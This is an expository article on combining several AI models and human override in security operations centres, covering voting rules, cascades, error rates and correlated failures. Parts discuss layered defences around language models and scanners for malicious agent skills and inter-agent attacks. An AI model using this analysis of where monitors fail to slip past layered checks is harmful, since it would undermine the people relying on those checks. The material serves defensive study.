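# Model ensembles and human override in automated security systems

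## Automated security pipelines and their two kinds of backup

An automated security system is software that monitors an organisation's computers, networks and accounts, flags events that look like attacks, and in some cases acts on them without waiting for a person. Larger organisations usually run such software from a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors their systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. AI models now do part of this work, and organisations have two broad ways of catching the models' mistakes before they cause damage. One is to add more models, in the hope that another will catch an attack the first misses. The other is to keep people who can overrule the software, or do its job when it stops working.

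### From sensor to review

Security staff call the chain of steps from an event to the response a pipeline. In *The Augmented Analyst*, Hubbard (2026) writes that every SOC collects data, detects threats in it, triages the alerts, investigates the ones that matter and responds to the real ones. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen months in the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts and one kind of alert kept coming up.

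A computer on the campus network opens an encrypted connection to an address that matches the default pattern for Cloudflare tunnels. Cloudflare is an internet infrastructure company, and a tunnel makes a machine inside a network reachable from outside. Students set up tunnels for their own projects, but intruders can also use them to get back in later. The network monitor, which is the sensor here, cannot read the encrypted traffic, but it can read the destination's name, which the computer sends in plain text while setting up the connection. A detector matches that name to a stored pattern and raises an alert.

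Many alerts come from other sources. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 SOC staff for the training organisation SANS, found that 86% of respondents act on alerts from the protection software on individual machines. It also found that 78% act on automated alerts from the SIEM, the central system where a SOC collects and searches its logs, and 77% act on reports from users.

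A first-line analyst then triages the alert, deciding whether it is harmless or needs a closer look. At the university, this meant checking four kinds of system in turn. Reputation services show whether anyone has reported the outside address as malicious. The SIEM shows which internal address made the connection. A log of address assignments shows which device held that address at the time, and a registration portal shows whose device it is. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab and pasting them into the next.

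The decision took little of the time. On a campus where students run their own devices, a tunnel is ordinary, and analysts mostly closed these alerts as harmless. A bank might well treat the same evidence as a threat. Its SOC would then respond by isolating the machine from the network, locking the user's account, or blocking the address or the action. Scripted response platforms, known as SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), already carry out some of these steps. However, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) note in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* that these platforms still need a lot of customisation and manual work.

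The last step is review. The analyst files a closing report, which the SOC can later use to check its detectors. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules at a company that monitors security for other organisations, describes staff matching alerts to incident reports to see how many real incidents each rule had found.

A layer is any component of this pipeline that gives a verdict on an alert, an input or an action. It can be an AI model, a fixed set of rules or a person.

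### What AI models do, and with how much authority

Independent evidence on this is scarcer than the marketing suggests. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found only nine that used real SOC alerts or a live deployment. Of the rest, 65 relied on public benchmarks and 13 on simulations or other limited evidence.

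In Crowley's survey, 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them a defined part of how the SOC works. The other 43% use them informally, often one analyst at a time, with no agreed way of checking the output.

Many security practitioners use large language models, but few let them act on their own. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts about the models from cybersecurity forums on Reddit. Practitioners mostly described using them as decision support. Fewer had built them into triage with a person in the loop, and they rarely gave a model full control over stopping an attack. The posts end in September 2025, and nobody can verify who wrote them, so they are better evidence of this general pattern than of today's proportions.

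Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in more detailed interviews that ran until April 2026. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, they spoke to 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. About half could imagine a model someday finding anomalies in logs and raising alarms by itself, but one objected that "you cannot roll the dice when generating alarms." Phishing detection was further along, and one SOC had run a model on more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filter. For triage, most wanted assistance rather than automation. At least one SOC was using a model in production to write reports. The most ambitious case was a company with more than 150,000 employees that had automated parts of incident response. Its system triages "impossible traveller" alerts, where one account logs in from two distant places within an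 implausibly short time.

The interviewees disagreed about whether a model should be allowed to act. One analyst thought delay was the greater danger, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. A SOC manager worried that a model would disrupt the business by isolating a critical server or blocking a legitimate partner's domain. These positions seem compatible if a model has more authority over actions that are easier to undo.

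In the university SOC, the researchers built an AI agent with limited authority. It takes in a ticket, performs the lookups described above and drafts the closing report. All its tools are read-only, so it cannot close a ticket, disable an account or change anything on the network. A run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but does no other harm. Six experienced analysts used the agent on 108 tickets. They reused some or all of its text on 91% of them but kept its verdict on only 67%. The analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and read its reasoning before they ruled, so the 67% doesn't measure its accuracy. It does show that they judged the agent's evidence separately from its verdict and accepted the evidence much more readily.

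### Misses, false alarms and the rarity of attacks

A layer can make two kinds of error. A miss is a real attack or harmful action that it lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it flags or blocks.

People draw the line between the two kinds of case in different places. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21, and found that most supposed false positives were "benign triggers", in which the detector correctly found what it was looking for but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation, as with the campus tunnels. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, put real attacks that fail in a category of their own. The SOC in *Ruling the Unruly* generally reports an incident only if at least one step of the attack succeeded, and it counts an alert as a true positive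 only if the investigation led to a report. It therefore usually classes a failed break-in with a student's web server. False-alarm rates from two SOCs are comparable only if both count alerts the same way.

By any of these definitions, most alerts turn out to be unimportant. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tests AI agents on first-line triage, also notes this. In the data behind *Ruling the Unruly*, one educational institution accounted for more than 28 million alerts.

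When attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a triage model receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 100 are attacks. If it misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless alerts, it catches 90 attacks and flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless alerts. An analyst who reviews all 585 flagged alerts will find that about 15% are attacks.

In general, if *p* is the share of alerts that are attacks, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

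share of flagged alerts that are attacks = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

With *p* = 0.01, harmless alerts outnumber attacks 99 to 1, so even a 5% false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correctly flagged attacks. If half of all alerts were attacks, about 95% of the alerts the same model flagged would be real attacks. Catching every attack would raise that share only from 15% to about 17% at *p* = 0.01, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to nearly 48%.

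So false alarms take up most of the analysts' day. Making the detector less sensitive, or letting a model close the dull alerts without human review, would reduce that work but tend to cause more misses. A miss can lead to a breach, which is much worse than the few minutes an analyst usually loses to a false alarm, so most of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted language models to err towards false alarms. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," and the practitioners were becoming less worried about false alarms than about attacks that a trusted model might dismiss.

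### More components, and people who can step in

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job. Diversity is the degree to which those components fail on different cases. If the university ran its tunnel detector on two servers, one would carry on if the other crashed. But an intruder who used a tunnel with an unfamiliar address would get past both, because both compare the address with the same pattern. Replacing the second copy with a detector that ignores addresses and looks for machines sending out unusual amounts of data might catch that intruder. The new detector would also make its own mistakes. One manager told Thurner and colleagues about a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft.

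An ensemble combines several models' verdicts on the same case into one. The combining rule matters a great deal, since acting when any one model objects gives very different results from following a majority vote.

Human backup also comes in two forms. The first is override, a person's power to stop, reverse or replace an automated decision while the system is running. The university analysts did something close to this on 34 of their 108 tickets, deleting the action the AI agent had proposed and filing a report that recommended none. (In two of these cases someone had already taken the action.) They never added an action that the agent had not suggested. Override of this kind removes false alarms, but it does not catch an attack that both the model and the analyst consider harmless. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking, makes such agreement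 more likely.

Manual fallback means keeping the service going by hand when the automation is unavailable or nobody trusts it. Override needs a running system and someone in a position to see its decisions, whereas fallback needs staff, access and procedures that work without the system. Fallback was easy to provide at the university because the agent only copied what analysts already did by hand. But during maintenance, three analysts asked when the agent would be back, and by the end one was saying "I don't work tickets without the Companion," using the researchers' name for it. That analyst could still override every verdict, but it is much less clear whether the same person would be quick and accurate without the tool after another year.

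When a layer breaks, until someone steps in, it can either fail open, letting everything through, or fail closed, blocking everything. If a model that scans incoming email crashes, for example, the mail server can deliver messages unscanned or hold them all. Failing open means a miss rate of 100% for as long as the fault lasts, and failing closed means a false-alarm rate of 100%. In the earlier example of 10,000 daily cases, a full day's outage would let through 100 attacks or block 9,900 harmless cases. The right choice depends on what the layer protects and how long the organisation can do without it. Some designs avoid the choice by handing the work to a person. When an investigation by the university's agent ran over its time limit, the software stopped it and reported a failure, and an analyst still had to close the ticket.

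All of this assumes that somebody notices the fault. A model that runs normally but gives a wrong answer doesn't trigger any of these mechanisms. On one ticket, the university's agent named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in anything it had looked up, and nothing in the draft showed that the address was made up. The analyst found the error by asking where the address had come from.

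### The multiplication argument

Errors like that one are the main reason to have a second layer check the first, and people usually justify the second layer by multiplying the two miss rates. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks, and an attack must get past both to succeed. If the layers fail independently, the chance that both miss a given attack is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. Of the 100 attacks in the day's alerts, the first layer misses 10 and the second catches nine of those. A third independent layer with the same miss rate would reduce the share of attacks that succeed to 0.1%, or one attack every ten days.

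The sum is the same whatever the layers are made of, so it supports both kinds of backup. The second layer could be an analyst with the power to override or another model. Some practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues imagined one AI agent assigned to point out another's mistakes. In either arrangement, the second layer has to examine the cases that the first one passed as harmless. An analyst who sees only flagged alerts can remove false alarms but can't catch the threats that the first layer missed.

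The other condition is that the two layers miss attacks independently. The chance that both miss is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate *on the attacks that the first one missed*. In the argument, this second rate is 10%, which is the second layer's miss rate across all attacks. But the attacks that got past the first layer may well be the difficult ones. If the second layer misses half of them, the pair misses 5% of all attacks, five times the 1% calculated by assuming independence. If it misses all of them, as an exact copy of the first layer would, the pair misses 10%, the same as the first layer alone.

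## Rules for combining several verdicts

The multiplication argument depends on the rule that a flag from either layer is enough to stop an attack. Other combining rules produce different mixes of misses and false alarms from the same verdicts. This section compares them using the earlier example of 10,000 alerts a day, 100 of them attacks. Three models each check every alert, and each model misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless alerts. The models are assumed for now to err independently, and the next section reworks the example with shared errors.

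### Counting flags

The simplest rules count the models that flag an alert and act if the count reaches a cutoff *M*. With *N* models, *M* = 1 means that any one flag is enough, and *M* = *N* means that all must flag. An attack gets through if more than *N* − *M* models miss it, and a harmless alert causes a false alarm if at least *M* models flag it. The binomial formula gives both rates:

miss rate = Σ C(*N*, *k*) *m*ᵏ(1 − *m*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *N* − *M* + 1 to *N*

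false-alarm rate = Σ C(*N*, *k*) *f*ᵏ(1 − *f*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *M* to *N*

As before, *m* and *f* are the miss and false-alarm rates. C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* models out of *N*. For example, under a two-of-three vote with *m* = 0.1, the chance that exactly two models miss an attack is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and the chance that all three miss it is 0.001, so the vote misses 2.8% of attacks.

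| Rule | Attacks missed a day | False alarms a day | Share of flagged alerts that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Any one of three flags | 0.1 | 1,412 | 7% |
| At least two of three flag | 2.8 | 72 | 58% |
| All three flag | 27.1 | 1 | 98% |

Raising an alarm when any one of three models flags a threat nearly eliminates misses but almost triples false alarms. Requiring all three to flag it has the opposite effect. A two-of-three vote produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single model, because at least two models must be wrong for the vote to be wrong.

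That advantage depends on the models being about equally good. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained seven text-message spam filters and tried all three rules. A majority vote of the best three filters caught 99.2% of a sample of spam. A vote of all seven caught 89.0%, because the three good filters were no longer a majority and the weakest of the other four caught only 62% by itself. Under the any-one rule, going from three filters to seven reduced misses from 0.40% to 0.21% of spam but raised false alarms from 2.9% to 11.4% of legitimate messages, because the rule passes on every filter's false alarms.

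The rules also differed when the researchers disguised spam by replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. With three filters, a majority vote misses any message that fools two of them. It caught 45% of the disguised spam, while the any-one rule still caught 83% and the all-must-flag rule caught 18%.

In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2025) used 1,000 synthetic messages between AI agents, half of them attacks, to test a language model, four fixed text patterns and a check on senders' behaviour. The language model, Gemma 4 12B, was much better than the other components, and alone it caught 419 attacks and raised 57 false alarms. Under the any-one rule, the other components added 27 false alarms and no detections. A majority vote cut the false alarms to 23 but caught only 158 attacks, because the patterns and the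 behaviour check rarely supplied the second flag.

With a more cautious model, Qwen3 8B, the any-one rule helped, raising detections from 217 to 276, but it also raised false alarms from 11 to 58. Lowering that model's threshold worked better. On the half of the messages held out for testing, it raised the share of attacks caught from 40% to 69% and the false-alarm rate only from 1.6% to 4.1%. It therefore seems worth tuning one model before adding another.

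Requiring agreement removes false alarms only if the models raise them on different cases. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found this pattern among five models reading security logs. In one comparison of 37 distinct false alarms, only one came from two models, and none came from three or more. The study did not compare misses in the same way, because a model that misses an attack often leaves no output to compare.

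### Unequal votes

A weighted vote multiplies each model's verdict by a weight, adds the results and flags the alert if the total passes a threshold. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. If the models err independently, their error rates determine the best weights. A flag multiplies the odds that an alert is an attack by (1 − *m*)/*f*, which is 18 in the example, and a verdict of "harmless" multiplies them by *m*/(1 − *f*), or about 0.105. Adding the logarithms of these factors across the models amounts to a weighted vote. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that such a vote is optimal when errors are independent given the true answer, and proves that it can be suboptimal when they are not.

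Weighting votes by reliability can add little accuracy in practice. Bai, Jelodar and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models*, weighted three models by measured reliability and had them sort 200 malware samples into families. The weighted vote was right on 73.5% of samples, one sample fewer than a plain vote (74.0%), while the best single model was right on 71.0%. With three similar weights, any two models that agree outvote the third, so the weights matter only when all three disagree. Weighting also does little about shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which tested panels of language models as judges, weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panels lost because their members were not independent.

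A designer can also give one model's verdict more weight than the others. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (Grasso, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) combines three models trained to find security flaws in C and C++ functions. One reads the source code as text, one reads its syntax tree, and one reads a graph of the paths that execution can take. The rule flags a function as vulnerable if the text model does, or if both of the other models do. On a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, this rule was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for a two-of-three vote and 73% for the text model alone.

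The rule keeps every flag that the majority vote raises and adds those that the text model raises alone. It can therefore reduce misses but not false alarms. If the paper's recall figures refer to vulnerable functions, false alarms would have fallen from about 28% of safe functions with the text model alone to about 23% with the combination. That is impossible, because the rule keeps all the text model's flags. The figures are probably averages over vulnerable and safe functions, so accuracy is the safer comparison.

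The balanced test set also makes the rule look better than it is. In the dataset the functions came from, safe ones outnumber vulnerable ones by more than 18 to 1, so each flaw found would come with many more false alarms than in the balanced test. In the shared example, giving one model a deciding vote would reduce misses from 2.8 a day under majority voting to 1.9, but raise false alarms from 72 a day to 519.

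### Abstaining when the models disagree

A set of models can be configured to decide an alert only when enough of them agree and to escalate the rest to a person. This reduces both kinds of automated error but gives people more work. Suppose the three models in the example decide only when they are unanimous. Each day they wrongly clear 0.1 attacks and wrongly flag about one harmless alert, but they send analysts 1,438 alerts, of which only 27 are attacks.

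Karbab (2026), in *Quantifiable Uncertainty*, built a malware detector that runs one language model five times on the same evidence, with some randomness in each run. It measures disagreement by the entropy of the votes, which is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 for a 4–1 split and 0.97 for a 3–2 split. At the default cutoff of 0.80, the detector abstains on 3–2 splits. With this setting it sent 4.2% of files to people and had miss and false-alarm rates of 1.6% each. At a cutoff of 0.60 or lower, it also abstains on 4–1 splits. This reduced misses to 0.5% and false alarms to 0.3%, but people had to examine 14.8% of files. With the most permissive setting, people examined only 0.5% of files, but the detector missed 4.1% of malware. No cutoff helps when all five runs classify malware as harmless, and runs of the same model may well make the same mistakes.

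### A model that reads the other verdicts

Another option is to give a model the other layers' verdicts, usually with their reasons and evidence, and let it decide. Such a model can reduce either error, depending on which verdicts it can overturn and how much evidence it needs to do so.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes an alert-triage system in which one AI agent proposes a verdict, another looks for contradictions and missing evidence, and a Judge agent either decides or asks for another round of investigation. Because a closed alert might never be reviewed again, the Judge needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. The Judge corrected 31 wrong proposals and reversed no correct ones. The full system missed 3.1% of attack alerts, while the best of five simpler methods missed 40.4%. It also escalated more of all alerts, 18.4% compared with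 8.5–14.0% for the simpler methods.

But those results come from an unusually easy mix of alerts. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so simply escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts.

More often, the reading model filters other detectors' findings. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) tested scanners for malicious "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents. In one scanner, a language model that reviewed earlier findings cut the false-alarm rate from 17.3% to 7.0% or 10.3%, depending on the model. Such a filter can also discard real attacks. Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model in a simulated company network, where it removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also 31–44% of the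 attacks.

Designers can limit that damage by making a flag harder to overturn. Canale let the model close an alert only if the model was at least 90% confident and the earlier stages had not rated the risk as very high. This recovered about a third of the lost attacks. The skill scanner in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) lets its language model overturn a finding from fixed patterns only if the model's confidence is at least 0.8. With this threshold, the language model introduced 23% fewer misses on the researchers' validation set.

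### Routers and cascades

A router assigns each case to one model before any model has judged it, and that model's verdict becomes the output unchecked. If the three models in the example are equally good at everything, a router still misses 10 attacks and raises 495 false alarms a day. It can reduce both errors only if the models have different strengths and it can match each case to the right one. Among Grasso and colleagues' three models, the text model was best on memory errors, the syntax tree on faulty error handling, and the execution graph on timing conflicts between parts of a program. But a router would have to predict the type of flaw before any model had found one, which may be why combining the verdicts was more practical.

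In a cascade, a cheap layer decides the easy cases and passes the rest to a more expensive one. The effect depends on which cases it passes on. Suppose two of the example's models form a cascade. If the cheap one passes on only the 585 alerts it flags, both must flag an alert before anyone acts, and the pair misses 19 attacks and raises about 25 false alarms. If it passes on only the 9,415 alerts it considers harmless, one flag is enough, and the pair misses one attack and raises about 965 false alarms. (A later section deals with the economics of cascades.)

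Many cascades instead pass uncertain cases to the next layer. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) tested fast models that close a web request as harmless, raise an alert or escalate the request to a slower layer. The slower layer had room for 5% of harmless traffic. One detector, trained without any examples of path traversal (attacks that manipulate a file path to reach forbidden files), escalated only 50% to 81% of these attacks, depending on the training run. Two commercial models escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks of each type, but the attacks were public and may have been in their training data.

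In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) paired a language model with Burp Suite, a commercial scanner that sends attack strings to a website and analyzes the responses. Their 200 test cases came from two deliberately insecure practice sites and included 87 real vulnerabilities. The scanner found 70 of the 87 and raised 21 false alarms. The language models alone found nearly all 87 but wrongly flagged 50–85% of the harmless cases, so the researchers used them only to check the scanner's findings.

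The result depended on whether the model judged findings together or separately. The scanner groups its findings by web address into about 30 alerts, and all 21 false findings were in about five alerts that also contained real ones. When the model gave one verdict per alert, it could not dismiss a false finding without also dismissing the real ones in that alert. At best it removed 9 of the 21 false findings, while the share of vulnerabilities found dropped from 80.5% to 51.7%. When the system resent each request and the model judged each finding separately, it removed 10 false findings and still found 55.2% of vulnerabilities, or 62.1% with more detailed instructions.

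Separate judgements can in principle always match bundled ones, since the model could give every finding in a bundle the same verdict. The measured gain is much less certain, because it includes the removal of only one more false finding and the difference between the two sets of instructions was not statistically significant. Even the best version removed 16 real findings along with 10 false ones, which is a poor result if missing a vulnerability is worse than spending a few extra minutes on checking.

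### How the cost of each error decides the rule

The shared example shows how to choose a cutoff. Each day, 2.7 attacks and about 1,340 harmless alerts are flagged by exactly one of the three models, or one attack for every 496 harmless alerts. The any-one rule acts on these alerts, while the two-of-three vote ignores them. Acting on them is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 496 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes five minutes to clear, that is about 41 hours of an analyst's time. A serious breach does far more harm than losing that much time, but many missed attacks do not lead to one.

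Exactly two models flag another 24.3 attacks and about 71 harmless alerts. The all-must-flag rule ignores these, which makes sense only if a miss does less than about three times as much harm as a false alarm. Between those two limits, the two-of-three vote results in the least total harm of the three rules.

The limits depend on the share of alerts that are attacks. If half of alerts were attacks, the any-one rule would be worth using once a miss did about five times as much harm as a false alarm. Tests on balanced data therefore make lenient rules look better than they would be in most SOCs.

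The harm from a false flag also depends on what the system does next. For messages that carry bank alerts and login codes, Salman and colleagues recommend requiring a majority or all of the filters to flag a message, because blocking a real code can lock someone out of an account. For marketing-heavy traffic, they accept a rule that needs only one flag from five or seven filters. A SOC could apply the same reasoning to a single alert, opening a ticket if any model flags it but locking the user's account only if all of them do.

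## Why redundant components fail together

The cutoffs above hold only if the three models err independently. Decades before language models existed, engineers studying reactor protection systems and flight-control software found that redundant components often do not fail independently, and most of the mathematics of dependent failures comes from them.

### Correlation between two layers

Take two layers that check the same attacks, and score each layer 1 for an attack it misses and 0 for one it catches. The average of a layer's scores is its miss rate, *m*₁ or *m*₂. Multiplying the two scores gives 1 only when both layers miss, so the average of that product is the joint miss rate. The covariance of the two scores is the joint miss rate minus *m*₁*m*₂. The correlation, *ρ*, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a score that averages *m* has a standard deviation of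 √(*m*(1 − *m*)). Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The first term multiplies the miss rates as if the models failed independently, and the second corrects for their correlation. For two of the example's models, which each miss 10% of attacks, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. A correlation of only 0.11 doubles the joint miss rate, from 1% to 2%. A correlation of 1 raises it to 10%, the rate if one model were an exact copy of the other. The correlation can't fall below −0.11, because the joint miss rate can't be negative.

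In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply this formula to defences around language models and point out that a second layer still helps at a positive correlation, as long as it blocks something the first lets through. At *ρ* = 0.3, the pair in the example misses 3.7 attacks a day. The second model stops 6.3 of the 10 attacks the first one missed, not the nine predicted by the multiplication argument.

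The formula holds only if both layers evaluate the same input. If one layer rewrites a message before passing it on, the next layer evaluates a different input. The same problem arises in testing when an attacker tailors a separate prompt to each defence. The results then show which goals an attacker can achieve against each layer, but not how often one prompt gets past both.

Correlations are also hard to compare between pairs, because *ρ* can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the maximum, with *m*₁ as the lower miss rate:

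highest possible *ρ* = √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₂) / (*m*₂(1 − *m*₁)))

For layers that miss 10% and 30% of attacks, the highest possible correlation between their misses is 0.51. At that value, the weaker layer misses every attack that the better one misses, so the pair catches no more attacks than the better layer alone. A reader who saw only the 0.51 might well think the overlap was moderate.

### Some cases are harder than others

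Even when separate teams write versions of a program independently, their mistakes may be related, as *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by letting such versions vote, on the assumption that teams that never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes.

They imagined all the programs that programmers might write to one specification, and defined *θ*(*x*) as the share of those programs that fail on input *x*. Two programs picked at random both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives

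joint failure rate = E[*θ*²] = E[*θ*]² + Var(*θ*)

E[*θ*] is the average of *θ*, which is also the failure rate of one randomly picked program, so the first term is again the result of the multiplication argument. Var(*θ*) is the variance, the average squared distance of *θ* from its mean. It is zero if every input that arises is equally hard, and positive otherwise. So whenever some inputs are harder than others, which is nearly always the case, independently written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

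Eckhardt and Lee use two coins to illustrate why redundant components fail together. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and each condition holds half the time. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the results were independent. The coins don't affect each other, but a tail on one makes it more likely that the second condition holds, and so more likely that the other coin also lands tails.

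The same reasoning applies to detectors, with attacks in place of inputs. Suppose 90 of the day's 100 attacks each get past a randomly built model 5% of the time, and the other ten get past it 55% of the time. The average miss rate is still 10%. But two such models both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of attacks, more than three times the 1% expected if their misses were independent. The variance of the miss rate across attacks is 0.0225, and dividing it by 0.1 × 0.9 gives the correlation, 0.25. This calculation doesn't require the models to share training data or a design flaw, so a measured correlation is not enough to show that two models have a common weakness, a point Yang also makes about AI judges.

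Low failure rates do not protect against this effect. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) works through an example with four possible programs and five possible inputs. All four programs correctly handle the most common input, which makes up 99% of demands, so every failure falls within the remaining 1%. A randomly picked program fails on 0.58% of demands. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of demands, but the true rate is 0.37%, or 110 times as high.

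Hard cases can also make a majority vote worse as models are added. If an attack defeats more than half of all possible models, each extra pair of models makes a wrong majority more likely. In the example with ten hard attacks, a two-of-three vote misses 6.4 attacks a day, a three-of-five vote misses 6.0 and a four-of-seven vote misses 6.1. With still more models, the number rises towards 10, the number a single model misses. The any-one rule, by contrast, misses 1.7 attacks a day with three models, and that number keeps falling towards zero as models are added, because some models catch even the hard attacks.

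Eckhardt and Lee prove that a majority vote does at least as well on average as a single version if no input causes more than half of the possible versions to fail. Even then, the gain can be far smaller than it would be if versions failed independently. In one of their hypothetical cases, no input caused more than a tenth of the versions to fail, and a single version failed about once in 5,000 runs. If the failures had been independent, five voting versions would have failed less than once in a billion runs, but it took seventeen to reach that level.

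These results are averages over all the programs that teams might build, so two particular programs might fail on entirely different inputs. The theory gives a good reason to expect correlated failures, but a SOC can't use it to calculate the joint miss rate of two detectors it has already bought.

### Layers built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption by letting teams use different development methods. If method A produces versions with difficulty *θ*_A(*x*) and method B produces versions with difficulty *θ*_B(*x*), then one version from each fails together at the rate

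joint failure rate = E[*θ*_A]E[*θ*_B] + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B)

A covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the same cases are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose half of the attacks arrive by email and half use stolen passwords. Models built by method A analyze message text and miss 2% of the email attacks and 18% of the password attacks. Models built by method B track account behavior and miss 18% of the email attacks and 2% of the password attacks. Every model therefore misses 10% of attacks overall. If the system uses one model of each kind, both miss 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36% of attacks, which is better than the 1% expected if their errors were independent. If it uses two models built by method A, both miss 1.64%.

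Littlewood and colleagues wondered whether this possibility would ever be more than a mathematical curiosity, since they saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. The covariance was positive in data from an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which the next section describes. It was negative in data from another experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived.

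A weaker result, more useful in practice, is that a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an A pair and a B pair, even if the covariance is positive. This holds because (*θ*_A − *θ*_B)² is never negative, so *θ*_A*θ*_B is never more than the average of *θ*_A² and *θ*_B². Littlewood and Miller also derived how to spread methods over versions in systems where one working version is enough. With five versions and three equally good methods, building two versions by each of two methods and one by the third is better than building three by one method.

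The methods need to be about equally good. If method B is much worse than method A, two models that use A may miss less than one of each, even if B fails in very different ways.

Majority voting is less predictable. Suppose three models are built by different methods and each misses 10% of attacks. One 5% of attacks fools the first and second models, another 5% fools the first and third, and another 5% fools the second and third. No attack fools all three, so the any-one rule misses nothing, but a two-of-three vote misses 15%, more than any model alone. Littlewood and colleagues warn that diversity can backfire this way, and Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best two-of-three system.

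### The common-cause fraction in safety engineering

Engineers who design shutdown systems for oil platforms and chemical plants usually estimate a single number, the share of a component's failures that also disable its backups, instead of modeling difficulty. They call this common-cause fraction the beta factor and write it *β*. Some papers on AI use *β* for the joint failure rate, so the common-cause fraction is *c* below.

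The method splits a component's failure rate *λ* into an independent part, (1 − *c*)*λ*, and a common part, *cλ*. If each of two components is out of action with probability *q*, the probability that both are out is roughly *cq* + ((1 − *c*)*q*)². For *q* = 0.1% and *c* = 10%, that is about 0.01%, or 100 times the 0.0001% expected if failures were independent. Nearly all of this probability comes from the common part, because the independent part shrinks with the square of *q*.

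The usual source for values is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) describes the standard's checklist of 37 questions in eight groups. Designers answer, for example, whether the cables of each channel run separately and whether different people maintain each channel. According to *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), the answers give a fraction between 0.5% and 5% for control electronics, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

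A worked example in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) shows how much this choice matters. The system has three pressure sensors with a two-of-three vote, and engineers test them once a year. With *c* at 10%, common causes account for about 93% of the sensors' calculated probability of failing when needed. The standard also multiplies *c* by 1.5 for a two-of-three vote. That change alone cuts the whole system's risk reduction factor from 777 to 717.

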